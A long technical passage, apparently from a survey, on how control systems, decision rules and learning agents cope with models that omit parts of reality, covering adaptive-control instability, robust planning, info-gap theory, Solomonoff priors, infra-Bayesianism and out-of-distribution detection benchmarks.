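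His counterexample has two state variables. The designer sets two numbers, the cost q of errors in the state relative to control effort, and the intensity σ of the disturbances that the filter should expect. The loop becomes unstable if the actuator's real gain, which is 1 in the model, exceeds

1 + 1/(d × f), where d = 2 + √(4 + σ) and f = 2 + √(4 + q)

With q and σ both at 1, a gain about 6 percent too high makes the system unstable, and with both at 10,000, an error of about 0.01 percent is enough. Engineers had often raised σ informally to make designs less sensitive to error, but here that makes the design more sensitive. Preparing for more of the uncertainty already in the model can therefore leave a design more fragile to an error outside it. Doyle did not dismiss LQG. He thought that suitably chosen fictitious noise in the filter might restore robustness, and he told designers to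 test the margins of each design separately.

Adaptive controllers go further and adjust their own gains while they run. By 1980, researchers had proved several such designs stable for any plant (the system under control) that met certain assumptions. One assumption was that the engineer knows the plant's relative degree, a whole number that fixes how strongly the plant damps fast signals. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when it is slightly wrong. In the standard notation for linear systems, their plant was:

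2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The controller's design assumed only the first factor. The second describes an extra response that is about 15 times faster and heavily damped, and it barely affects slow signals. It raises the relative degree from 1 to 3. The controller had to make the plant behave like the reference model 3/(s + 3), and its starting gains gave a stable loop. These were the outcomes:

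| Command signal | Disturbance at the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2, constant | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2, constant | 0.5 sin 8t | Unstable after a slow drift of the gains |
| 0, constant | 3, constant | Unstable after a slow drift of the gains |

At 16.1 radians per second, the real plant lags by half a cycle, so the feedback reinforces the oscillation it should cancel. The slow drift is more troubling, because it happened at every disturbance frequency the researchers tried with a constant command. The adaptation law changes each gain at a rate equal to a measured signal multiplied by the tracking error. If both contain a wave of the same frequency, with amplitudes c and a and a phase difference φ, their product has a constant part, and the gain k grows steadily:

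k(t) ≈ k(0) + ½ × a × c × cos φ × t

The law keeps adjusting the gains to remove an error that no setting of the gains can remove. The gains eventually reach values at which the fast, unmodelled part of the plant makes the loop unstable. A smaller disturbance only delays the instability. Halving the disturbance makes the drift four times slower, because both amplitudes in the formula halve. A linear controller with fixed gains does not have this problem, since a disturbance cannot affect its stability. The modelling error in these runs was therefore tolerable until learning changed the gains enough to make the loop unstable.

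In an earlier version under the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that the existing algorithms were not a serious practical alternative to other methods of control. In the milder 1985 version, they accepted the algorithms where a "safety net", such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable, could guarantee stability. In a commentary printed with the 1985 paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström suggested checking whether the incoming signals vary enough to learn from. If they don't, the controller can add small test signals of its own or switch adaptation off. He compared this to the common-sense rule against fitting a model to bad data. Rohrs and colleagues warned that test signals are not a complete solution, because they must be strong at low frequencies and large enough to overwhelm the disturbance.

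Robust adaptive control also changed the adaptation law. A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is below a set size. Leakage constantly pulls the gains back towards a preset value. Projection keeps the gains inside preset limits. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth version of projection to obtain robustness to unmodelled dynamics, for linear plants with constant properties and fully measurable states. These changes are an advance because they work without a description of the missing dynamics. However, the designer still has to choose numbers such as the size of the disturbance or the range of safe gains before the controller runs.

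### Treating every model as possibly wrong

Decision theorists have tried to build the suspicion of error into the choice of plan. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start with a set Q of structured models, which are the ones a decision maker has substantive reasons to consider, such as a scientific theory. The decision maker fears that none of them is correct and scores each plan f by:

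V(f) = min over p of [ E_p[u(f)] + min over q in Q of c(p, q) ]

Here u(f) is the utility of the plan's result, and E_p is the average under p. The outer minimum runs over all probability models p, including unstructured ones that nobody has a theory for. The penalty c(p, q) is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from q. The inner minimum measures the distance from p to the nearest structured model. An imagined adversary may therefore pick any model, but incurs a larger penalty for less plausible ones. The decision maker chooses the plan with the highest V.

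The most tractable penalty is λ times relative entropy. If Q holds a single model, this gives the "multiplier" criterion that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent published in 2001. A small λ penalizes departures from the structured models only lightly, which represents a great fear that those models are wrong. If λ is infinite, only the structured models count, and the formula becomes the worst-case rule of robust planning. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues therefore class an ordinary robust planner as neutral towards misspecification, because it is cautious about which model in the set is true but gives no weight to the possibility that all of them are false.

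With relative entropy, the minimum over p has a closed form:

V(f) = min over q in Q of −λ ln E_q[ exp(−u(f)/λ) ]

Suppose the agent with the coin has discarded the 0.3 model, so that Q contains only 0.6, and measures utility in dollars. At λ = 5, it values buying the 55-cent ticket at about 2.6 cents, so it buys. At λ = 2, the value is about minus 1.1 cents, so it declines, which is the right decision for a fair coin. The decision changed only because λ did, and the agent has not learned that the coin is fair. The penalty would also make it decline some tickets that were worth buying, and no number of tosses determines what λ should be.

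With relative entropy as the penalty, the criterion does not cover outcomes that all the models in Q leave out, even though the minimum runs over every p. The closed form contains only averages under models in Q, so the support limit from the previous section remains.

In the convoy's choice between a short and a long road, let utility be minus the hours of travel and λ be 1 hour. The criterion scores the short road at 9.7 hours and the long road at 6.7, so the convoy again takes the long road to the demolished bridge, and a smaller λ would not change its choice. If the builder had listed the 30-hour detour with a probability of two in a billion, the convoy would have taken the short road at λ = 1 hour. The criterion is extremely sensitive to disasters, but only to those the builder listed.

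A different penalty within the same theory would not help, because the limit follows from an axiom. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues assume that a decision maker is indifferent between two plans if they give the same result with probability one under every structured model. Suppose two convoy plans cost the same, but only one includes bridging equipment. If bridges cannot fail in any structured model, the axiom makes the plans equally good. In their main representation theorem, the penalty is therefore infinite for any model that allows an outcome excluded by every model in Q. To give the equipment any value, the builder must either add a structured model in which bridges can fail or give up the axiom and measure departures from the structured models differently, for example by the distance between outcomes.

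### Practical checks and their blind spots

In a predictive check, the builder simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. For the coin, the 0.6 model predicts about 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, with a standard deviation of about 15. The agent sees about 500, which is more than six standard deviations too few. Its odds in favour of that model are still 10²⁹ to 1, because the odds only compare the candidates with each other.

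A predictive check can detect only errors that affect the quantity it compares. Suppose the builder adds a fair coin to the list, but the real sequence of 1,000 tosses strictly alternates between heads and tails. The number of heads matches the fair-coin model perfectly, even though each toss can be predicted from the one before. Counting the switches between heads and tails would reveal the error, because there are 999 and a fair coin would produce about 500, but the builder has to think of this check.

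Calibration tests whether a model's predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. Grünwald and van Ommen divide the actual average squared error by the error that the program predicted, and a ratio above 1 shows overconfidence. This ratio revealed the failure of standard Bayes in their main experiment. But the best model on their list has a ratio of exactly 1 even though it is wrong about the noise at every data point. It assigns a variance of 1/40 to every point, while the real variance is zero at half of the points and 1/20 at the other half, so the errors cancel in the average. Separate ratios for the two kinds of point would reveal this, but only if someone knew to separate them.

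Builders often check a model on data they kept out of training. If they choose those data at random, the test has the same mix of conditions as the training set, so it gives little information about how the model will perform when conditions change. It may not even detect misspecification under constant conditions. Cross-validation, which repeats such a test on different parts of the data, had serious problems in Grünwald and van Ommen's set-up. A harder test leaves out a whole condition, such as every winter journey or every record from one site. This still tests the model only on kinds of change that the records contain, so a convoy model that passes on an unseen winter may still have no entry for a missing bridge.

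For a controller, the builder can also change the simulated plant, for example by varying its gain or adding fast dynamics, and run it with a persistent disturbance. The length of such a test matters as much as its severity. In the slow-drift runs of Rohrs and colleagues, the output appeared to settle for a long time while a gain inside the controller kept drifting towards instability. A tester who watched only the output and stopped early would have passed the controller. Cutting the disturbance to a third, perhaps to make the test more realistic, would have made the failure take about nine times as long to appear. Recording the internal gains too would have shown the drift long before the output did.

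## Deciding how far to widen the model, and at what cost

Dietterich's methods for unknown unknowns include adding to a model when its builder finds that it leaves something out. He argued that existing AI systems fail mainly because they have "a model of almost nothing". Cyc, Doug Lenat's decades-long project to build a large database of common-sense knowledge, was one attempt to do better. Dietterich also warned that every addition may bring in an error, and that inference can spread it, so the larger model may be less accurate than the one it replaced. He therefore advised builders to test their models continually. Web-search companies can do this because they process millions of queries a day, which gives them far more chances to find and remove errors than a convoy planner has.

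### The price of robustness

Even a correct addition has a cost, since a plan that allows for more usually gives up some performance in normal conditions. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim showed how to control this cost in linear programs, which are optimization problems with a linear objective and linear constraints. Suppose a plan uses an amount x_j of each of n items, and the cost per unit of item j may exceed its estimate by up to d_j. A fully worst-case plan assumes that all n costs reach their limits together. Bertsimas and Sim assume that at most Γ of them do, and set aside enough for the most harmful combination:

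reserve = max over sets S of at most Γ items of [ Σ over j in S of d_j × |x_j| ]

At Γ = 0 the planner treats every estimate as exact, and at Γ = n it plans for the full worst case. The problem stays a linear program for every Γ, so a builder can solve it for many values of Γ and see how much each increase in protection worsens the objective value.

In an invented example, a supply route has 20 legs, each with a 0.1 probability of a 2-hour delay. The planner must choose how many hours to hold in reserve.

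| Reserve | Delays covered | Probability that it is enough, independent legs | Probability that it is enough, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 h | 2 | 67.7% | 76.4% |
| 8 h | 4 | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| 12 h | 6 | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| 16 h | 8 | 99.99% | 98.0% |
| 40 h | 20 | 100% | 100% |

If the legs are independent, 8 hours is enough in about 96 percent of cases. Covering all twenty delays takes 40 hours, but the last 28 hours add only about 0.2 percentage points.

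In the last column, an ice storm delays all 20 legs with probability 0.02. At other times, each leg has an independent 0.082 probability of a delay. Each leg is still late one time in ten, so separate records for each leg would look the same as before. But the storm causes 40 hours of delay in total, and the 8-hour reserve runs out after the fourth leg. Doubling the reserve hardly helps. A 16-hour reserve would fail about 6 times in 100,000 if the legs were independent, but with the storm it fails about once in 50.

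Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, worked out how large such a budget should be for a Markov decision process. If states depart from the nominal model independently, with probabilities that add up to m, then with probability at least 1 − δ the number of departures is at most:

m + ⅓ L × (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

For the supply route, m is 2, and a δ of 0.05 gives 6.6, so a budget of six delays is enough. The exact calculation needs only four, but the formula uses only the sum of the probabilities. The formula also requires independence, which Mannor and colleagues defend on the grounds that different states are often only weakly linked in practice, but the ice storm links them completely.

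The builder could add the storm to the model, but Dietterich's warning would then apply. Suppose the planner wants the reserve to be enough 95 percent of the time. With the correct storm probability of 0.02, a reserve of 8 hours is enough. If the builder overestimates the probability as 0.06, the reserve must be at least 40 hours, five times as long.

### Uncertainty sets that change with the evidence

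A builder can also let the agent adjust the set as it learns. In *Beyond Confidence Regions* (2019), Petrik and Russell looked for the smallest set around the average model that would contain the true model with a chosen probability, but they worked from a fixed batch of data. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Derman, Mann and colleagues presented an early algorithm that updates the set while the agent acts.

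Their agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state. From these counts and a prior, it computes an average model p̄. Its uncertainty set contains every model p that satisfies:

Σ |p(s′) − p̄(s′)| ≤ ψ

In each episode, the agent updates p̄ and solves the robust planning problem to get a worst-case value Q for each action. It also computes w, an upper bound on the variance of Q, from a second equation of the Bellman type. This is the Uncertainty Robust Bellman Equation, or URBE:

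w(s, a) = β²/n(s, a) + γ² × (expected w at the next step, under the worst-case model)

Here n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a in state s, β is a constant and γ is the discount factor. The agent picks the action with the highest Q + ζ√w, where ζ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution for each action. A rarely tried action has a large w, so it sometimes gets a large bonus and the agent tries it again.

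The first experiment used a small game. A safe action always gave a reward of 0.14, and three others each gave 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. During the run, p changed from 0.001 to 0.8, then to 0.1, then to 0.9. A robust agent whose fixed set covered every p took the safe action throughout. If the four phases were equally long, an agent that knew each p would have averaged about 0.5 per round, more than three times the robust agent's 0.14. The URBE agent did better than an agent that explored in a similar way but had no uncertainty set.

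For larger tasks, Derman and colleagues replaced the table of counts with a neural network. In one task, a rover had 200 steps to cross a 10 by 10 grid, and every move towards the goal could end the mission with probability p. The agents trained at p = 0.005, and the uncertainty set held 15 values of p sampled between 0 and 1. The ordinary robust agent never reached the goal, even at p = 0.005. This is to be expected, because the largest of 15 values drawn uniformly from that range is typically about 0.94, and an agent that plans for that much risk will not move towards the goal. The new agent did well at p = 0.005 and still reached the goal at p = 0.2.

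In the last task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. After training had converged, the researchers lengthened the pole from 0.75 to 1.25. The new agent recovered its full reward, and the ordinary robust agent did not. However, to save computation, the neural-network version does not move its uncertainty set. It keeps a fixed list of sampled models and adds only the exploration bonus. The recovery is therefore evidence for continued exploration, but provides little evidence about the effect of moving the set.

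The version that moves its set can still be slow to respond. Suppose an action led to the good state in 90 of 100 trials, and the true probability then drops from 0.9 to 0.1. With ψ = 0.2, the set contains the probabilities within 0.1 of the running average. If the later results match the new probability and the prior counts are negligible, the true model stays outside the set until the average falls to 0.2, which takes another 700 trials. Derman and colleagues also kept ψ fixed, because optimizing it while the average moved would have been too computationally difficult.

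*Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of robust planning, describes a growing trend towards such sets. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) estimate the centre of the set from the latest transition alone, without storing a model. Their set contains every mixture (1 − R) × p + R × q, where p is the unknown process that generates the data and q is any distribution over the listed states. An adversary can send the agent to any listed state with probability R, even one that p rules out. This avoids the zero-probability limit of CVaR, but the builder must still supply R and the list. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) allows errors in both rewards and transitions, each within a "robustness budget" around a nominal model.

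*Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (Choi and Li, 2025) shrinks the set instead of moving it. An unmanned aircraft alternates between moving and sensing in an area where hidden threats may detect it. Before the mission, intelligence supplies a short list of threat prototypes, such as a radar that transmits continuously or one that switches on and off. The aircraft first plans for the worst prototype at each location, then drops prototypes as its observations make them implausible. In simulations, the aircraft collected more reward and was exposed to detection less often than with planners that used a single model or a fixed set.

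Choi and Li's guarantee holds only while the true prototype remains in the set. If the enemy does something that no prototype describes, the aircraft will still tend to drop the prototypes that fit worst, much as the coin-watching agent settled on the nearer of two false models. Its plan then becomes less cautious than it would have been with a fixed set, although it has learned nothing about the real threat.

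Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, make their agent less cautious on a schedule. Early on, the agent values each action pessimistically, using a low quantile of its posterior beliefs. As data accumulate, it moves to higher quantiles and explores more. The correction for uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. Reducing caution this way is reasonable under their assumptions of a finite list of states and one true transition model that never changes. If the world changes late in the run, the change comes when the agent is least cautious.

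### Info-gap decision theory

All these methods require the builder to say how large an error the set should allow. In info-gap decision theory, which Yakov Ben-Haim set out in *Information-Gap Decision Theory* (2001), the planner instead gives a best estimate and a minimum requirement, and asks how wrong the estimate could be before a plan fails to meet the requirement.

For a journey with estimated time T, the theory uses a family of nested sets, one for each h from zero upwards:

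U(h) = every time t with |t − T| ≤ h × s

The scale s is larger when the estimate is less reliable, and h has no upper limit, so nobody has to name a worst case. The robustness of a plan is the largest h for which every time in U(h) still meets the requirement. Suppose the estimate for the convoy's short road is 4 hours with a scale of 2, and the estimate for the long road is 6 hours with a scale of 1. With a deadline of 12 hours, the short road's robustness is (12 − 4)/2 = 4 and the long road's is 6, so the planner takes the long road. With a deadline of 7 hours, the figures are 1.5 and 1, so the planner takes the short road. The choice changes at a deadline of 8 hours, which is useful to know if the commander can relax the deadline.

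Moshe Sniedovich objected in *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) and other papers that the method still searches outward from one estimate. If the uncertainty is severe, that estimate may be badly wrong, and performance near it is weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Suppose an unknown quantity may lie anywhere from 0 to 100 and the estimate is 10. Plan A works up to 15 and fails everywhere above. Plan B fails only between 11 and 12. With a scale of 1, A has a robustness of 5 and B has 1, so the theory ranks A higher, although A fails over 85 percent of the range and B over 1 percent. Sniedovich also argued that the theory is a form of worst-case planning, and that engineers already knew its measure of robustness as a radius of stability.

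Ben-Haim replies that a conventional worst-case planner must know how bad things can get, and often nobody does. Even a poor estimate may be the only information the planner has to start from. He has also given conditions under which the more robust plan is more likely to meet the requirement, even though the planner doesn't know the probabilities. This defence works well when small errors are more likely than large ones, as with ordinary measurement error. But after a sudden change in the world, the truth may be far from the old estimate. With the bridge demolished, the long road takes 30 hours, which corresponds to an h of 24. Some set in the family contains this case, but the long road's robustness of 6 gives no protection against it, yet the planner with a 12-hour deadline still sends the convoy that way.

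### Leaving room for the unlisted

Some philosophers and economists have tried to include unlisted possibilities in the model. In 1970, the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed adding a catch-all hypothesis, which states that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and giving it some probability. But Bayes' rule also needs a likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and this is hard to specify for the catch-all because "something else" does not predict anything in particular.

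A builder can make up a likelihood for a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the agent that watches the fair coin gives a probability of 0.01 to a catch-all that treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and splits the rest between its false models of 0.3 and 0.6. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, it still favours the 0.6 model over the catch-all at about 50 to 1. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, it favours the catch-all at nearly 600,000 to 1. Moving only 0.01 of the initial probability to the catch-all was enough for the agent to abandon both false models. But this catch-all is one more listed model, which assumes independent tosses and a constant bias, so it too would fail to detect a strict alternation of heads and tails.

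In *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn propose an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. It includes a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true, but leaves its likelihood unspecified. The agent can still compare the listed hypotheses with each other, assuming one of them is true. When somebody formulates a new hypothesis, the agent gives it a prior probability taken from the catch-all's share, then evaluates it on the old data.

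For example, suppose a convoy planner assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that one trip in ten is late and 0.1 to the catch-all. Three of the last ten trips were late. A staff officer then suggests that raiders are active and that three trips in ten will be late. The planner moves 0.04 from the catch-all to this hypothesis. The old records are about 4.6 times as probable under it, so its probability among the two listed hypotheses rises to about 17 percent. Before the officer spoke, the planner could not have computed the probability that something unlisted was happening, or the average result of any plan, because both require the catch-all's missing likelihood. An agent can use this method to add a new hypothesis but must get the hypothesis from elsewhere.

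Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø studied a similar step in decision theory. Under their rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), when a decision maker discovers new actions or consequences, the list of possible states grows but the relative probabilities of the old events stay the same. On the long road, a 6-hour trip was 19 times as likely as a 9-hour trip. If the planner learns of the 30-hour detour and gives it a probability of 0.1, the others become 0.855 and 0.045, still 19 to 1. The rule doesn't determine the 0.1. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021) that a discovery can also be a good reason to change the old ratios. For instance, the raids that later destroyed the bridge may also have caused the 9-hour trips.

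In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2017), Karni and Vierø go further and let the decision maker assign a probability and a utility to "a consequence I cannot describe". Suppose the planner puts this probability at 2 percent per trip and counts such an event as 50 lost hours, or 25 if the convoy carries extra equipment. The equipment then saves half an hour per trip on average, so it is worth carrying if it slows the convoy by less than that. Unlike the criterion of Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues, this method gives unlisted dangers some weight. However, no data support the 2 percent, the 50 hours or the 25. The calculation also gives no reason to pack bridging equipment instead of spare fuel.

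### A prior over every computable world

A sufficiently capable agent might avoid the problem by leaving nothing out. Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior in 1964 that includes every world a computer program can generate. It gives a sequence of observations x the probability:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The length is in bits, and the sum counts only minimal programs, meaning those with no shorter initial part that already produces x. Short programs get the most weight, but every computable world gets some. The prior also covers worlds with random events, as long as a program can compute their probabilities. It therefore includes the fair coin and every computable world in which somebody demolishes a bridge. Marcus Hutter later combined the prior with reward-maximizing planning in a theoretical agent called AIXI.

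This seriously challenges the claim that an agent is protected only against what its designers anticipated, because the designers need not anticipate anything. If K is the length of the shortest program for the true world, the expected sum of squared prediction errors over an infinite sequence of bits is at most K × ln(2)/2. For a K of 1,000 bits, this is about 347, and because the total is finite, the predictions eventually become accurate. A longer program only delays learning. If the fair coin needed a program 10 bits longer than the 0.6 model, the evidence would make up the difference in about 340 tosses. The agent also needs only a fixed format for its sensor data, so it has no list of states that could be incomplete.

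However, no program can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce x and which run for ever without producing it. A practical version has to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers. This again excludes any world that needs a longer or slower program, although the list of possible worlds may be far longer than one a person could write.

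The results also depend on the programming language. For prediction, changing the language only adds a constant to K, but the effect on actions can be much worse. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter built a prior that gives positive probability to every computable world but puts most of its weight on worlds where any departure from a certain policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as that policy keeps earning enough reward, the agent never departs from it and never finds out that the threat was false. Including the true world in the prior is therefore not enough if the agent doesn't collect the evidence for it.

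The agent is also part of the world it models, as Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss in *Embedded Agency* (2019). AIXI computes its actions outside its environment and exchanges only observations, actions and rewards with it. A real agent is smaller than its world, so it can't hold a complete model of it, and events in that world can damage the agent's computer. AIXI is also not computable, so its prior excludes any world that contains a second AIXI as an opponent. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a larger class of worlds that does contain such agents, but no real computer can run these agents exactly.

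Finally, some mistakes are permanent. Two worlds may look identical until the agent presses one of two buttons. In the first, the left button destroys the agent, and in the second, the right button does. Prior knowledge that covers both worlds equally can't guarantee survival, because the agent learns which world it is in only after it chooses. Proofs that an agent will eventually act well therefore usually assume that it can recover from its errors. The bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors doesn't remove this problem, because one of those errors may be fatal.

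### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish a theory in 2020, infra-Bayesianism, for agents whose worlds are too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Each hypothesis is a set of probability models instead of a single one. It commits itself on some features of the world and leaves the rest open. The agent gives each hypothesis H a prior weight, assumes the worst case within it, and chooses the policy π that maximizes:

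Σ over H of weight(H) × [ min over P in H of R(π, P) ]

This is robust planning when the agent has only one hypothesis, but an agent with several can also learn which of these partial descriptions is right. If it updated every model by Bayes' rule and then took the worst case, its later choices could conflict with its original plan. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by tracking two extra quantities for each model: its remaining weight and the reward at stake in events that did not occur.

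Suppose there are two hypotheses about the earlier slot machine, whose odds an unknown mechanism resets at every step. Hypothesis A keeps the earlier ranges, 0.3 to 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. Hypothesis B gives ranges of 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.9. If both hypotheses have equal weight, the average of the worst cases is 0.4 for always pulling the first arm and 0.25 for always pulling the second, so an agent that had to commit to one arm would choose the first. But if that arm pays only 350 times in 1,000 pulls, hypothesis B becomes almost impossible, and an agent that can learn switches to the second arm, which under A pays at least 40% of the time on average.

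The agent can act well when none of its hypotheses fully specifies the world, provided at least one of them contains it. If the mechanism lowered the second arm's probability to 0.1, A would be false as well. The builder could add a third hypothesis that allows any probability from 0 to 1 for both arms at every step. It can't be false, but its worst case is zero whatever the agent does, so it adds the same amount to every policy's score and never affects which policy the agent chooses.

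## Detecting a change that the model does not contain

An agent whose hypotheses have all become false can't start to adapt until it notices that something is wrong. It needs different methods for judging a single input and a stream of inputs. When it sees a single input, such as a camera image of an object it never learned to recognize, it may have to decide at once whether to trust its classification. In a stream, the change may only be visible across many inputs, as in a month of travel times where every trip looks normal but slow trips have become more common.

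### Anomaly scores and thresholds

For a single input x, a detector computes an anomaly score A(x) and compares it with a threshold τ. If the score is above τ, the detector rejects the input as foreign. Otherwise the agent treats it as familiar. One simple score is the distance to the nearest training example:

A(x) = min over training examples y of d(x, y)

*AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) also describes scores that detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how badly a system performs a task it can do well only on familiar ones. For example, the neural network that steered NavLab, an experimental self-driving van of the early 1990s, also reproduced the camera image. A poor reproduction suggested that the steering angle was unreliable.

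A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector rejects, and a miss is a foreign input that it accepts. Raising τ reduces false alarms but increases misses. The equal error rate is the false-alarm rate at the threshold where it equals the miss rate.

In his presidential address, Dietterich gave an early example of how hard it can be to reject unfamiliar inputs without also rejecting familiar ones. To monitor the health of streams, his group trained a classifier to recognize 54 groups of freshwater insects from photographs. It did well on test images of those groups, but real samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species. The classifier assigned every image to one of the 54 groups, so it labeled every leaf as an insect. When the researchers tried rejecting images on which the classifier had low confidence, the equal error rate, at which the share of foreign images accepted equals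 the share of familiar images rejected, was above 20 percent. If one image in a hundred is foreign, a detector with both error rates at 20 percent rejects about 25 familiar images for every foreign one it catches.

In the other example, the group trained an anomaly detector on the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 percent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

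### Detection in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later research concerns image classifiers. Researchers call it open-set recognition or out-of-distribution detection, often interchangeably, and usually report two numbers. AUROC is the probability that a random foreign input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that the detector misses when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones, which is a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

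Progress on standard tests has been slow. CIFAR-100 is a set of small images in 100 classes, and in a common test, a classifier trained on it must reject images from two similar collections. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of 80.3 percent and a miss rate of 54.8 percent for a 2017 baseline that uses only the classifier's highest class probability. Several newer methods in the same comparison reach an AUROC of about 81 percent. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 83.6 percent and a miss rate of 47.4 percent for its own method in one of its CIFAR-100 tests, the second-best result in that test.

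*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scores images by the curvature of a loss function, which measures how sensitive the network is to small changes and tends to be higher for unfamiliar images. The paper reports an average gain of 1.63 percent in AUROC over earlier methods. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, the largest curvature was 7.4 times its value for familiar images when the unfamiliar images were very different from the known classes, but only 2.2 times when they resembled them. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to assign such similar images to a known class with high confidence.

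*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark that consists entirely of near neighbours. Its images come from ImageNet-1k, a standard collection whose validation set has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes. Another group had relabelled that set and left 2,597 images without a class. Human annotators re-examined these images using reverse image search and AI-generated descriptions, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, originally labelled as an electric ray.

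The researchers combined eight trained classifiers with 21 detectors each. The best combination missed 64.4 percent of the foreign images at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. They also tested models that match images to text, and no combination of any kind had a miss rate below 51 percent. For one strong classifier, the miss rate was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, another recent benchmark. The test uses images that people had already mistaken for members of a known class, so the figures overstate the difficulty of detecting ordinary novelty. The figures are more relevant to the case of an opponent who disguises a new weapon as a familiar vehicle.

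### Absent familiar features

A deep classifier turns an image into a list of feature values z and then gives each class k a score called a logit:

logit of class k = Σ w(j, k) × z(j), summed over the features j

Max logit, a popular detector, rejects an image as novel if its highest logit is low. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that this works mainly because novel images lack features the network has learned, and that the network does not respond to anything new in them. In one of their networks, an image of a known class activated about ten features above a certain level, while an image of a novel class activated only about six.

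To test the idea, they trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and tested it on seven others. To find the features that respond to the object itself, they blurred the object and recorded which activations changed. For the image with the strongest novelty signal, features whose presence normally supports the predicted class lowered that class's logit by 6.2, and all other features together lowered it by about 1.3. Across 857 images of novel objects, these supporting features explained nearly all of the variation in the novelty score.

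The hypothesis also predicts specific errors. The detector should raise a false alarm when something covers a familiar object and hides its features. Blurring the known objects did reduce AUROC from 67 to 54 percent. When the familiar features are all present, the detector should miss anything novel that appears with them. Dietterich's later example is an elephant with wings, which a classifier still recognizes as an elephant. A familiar object can also prevent the detector from flagging a novel one in the same picture, so Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each by itself.

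Training on more classes helps a network detect novelty because it gives the network more features. Adding 80 classes to the 10 that the detector had to know raised AUROC from 76 to 89 percent. Dietterich expected very large general-purpose models to bring further improvement. A one-wheeled electric board would still be novel to such a model, but the model should have features that distinguish it from known objects.

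As part of their hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer predicted that max logit would beat the Mahalanobis method, which measures an input's distance from the average of each class in feature space. In their tests it did so by a wide margin. But in the 2026 tests by Rozumnyi and colleagues, refined versions of the Mahalanobis method were the best detectors for six of the eight classifiers. These versions first scale every feature vector to the same length, which removes the drop in total activation that Dietterich and Guyer observed. The largest current networks therefore seem to hold some information about novelty beyond the absence of familiar features, although it was not enough to detect even half of the foreign images in these tests.

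### Limits in principle

Some limits would remain even with a perfect network. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect foreign data. They call detection learnable for a set of situations if a single algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes as close as desired to the lowest achievable error in every one of them. They proved that detection is not learnable for the set of all situations, except by trivial classifiers. This is because a familiar source and a foreign one can produce the same input. The best decision then depends on how common each source is, which cannot be learned from the training data.

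Even without overlap, detection is often not learnable. Suppose the familiar inputs are numbers, and the training data include 1.71 and 1.73. Whether 1.72 is familiar or foreign depends on facts not in the data. Fang and colleagues proved this kind of result for classifiers of limited complexity, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that removing that limit doesn't help.

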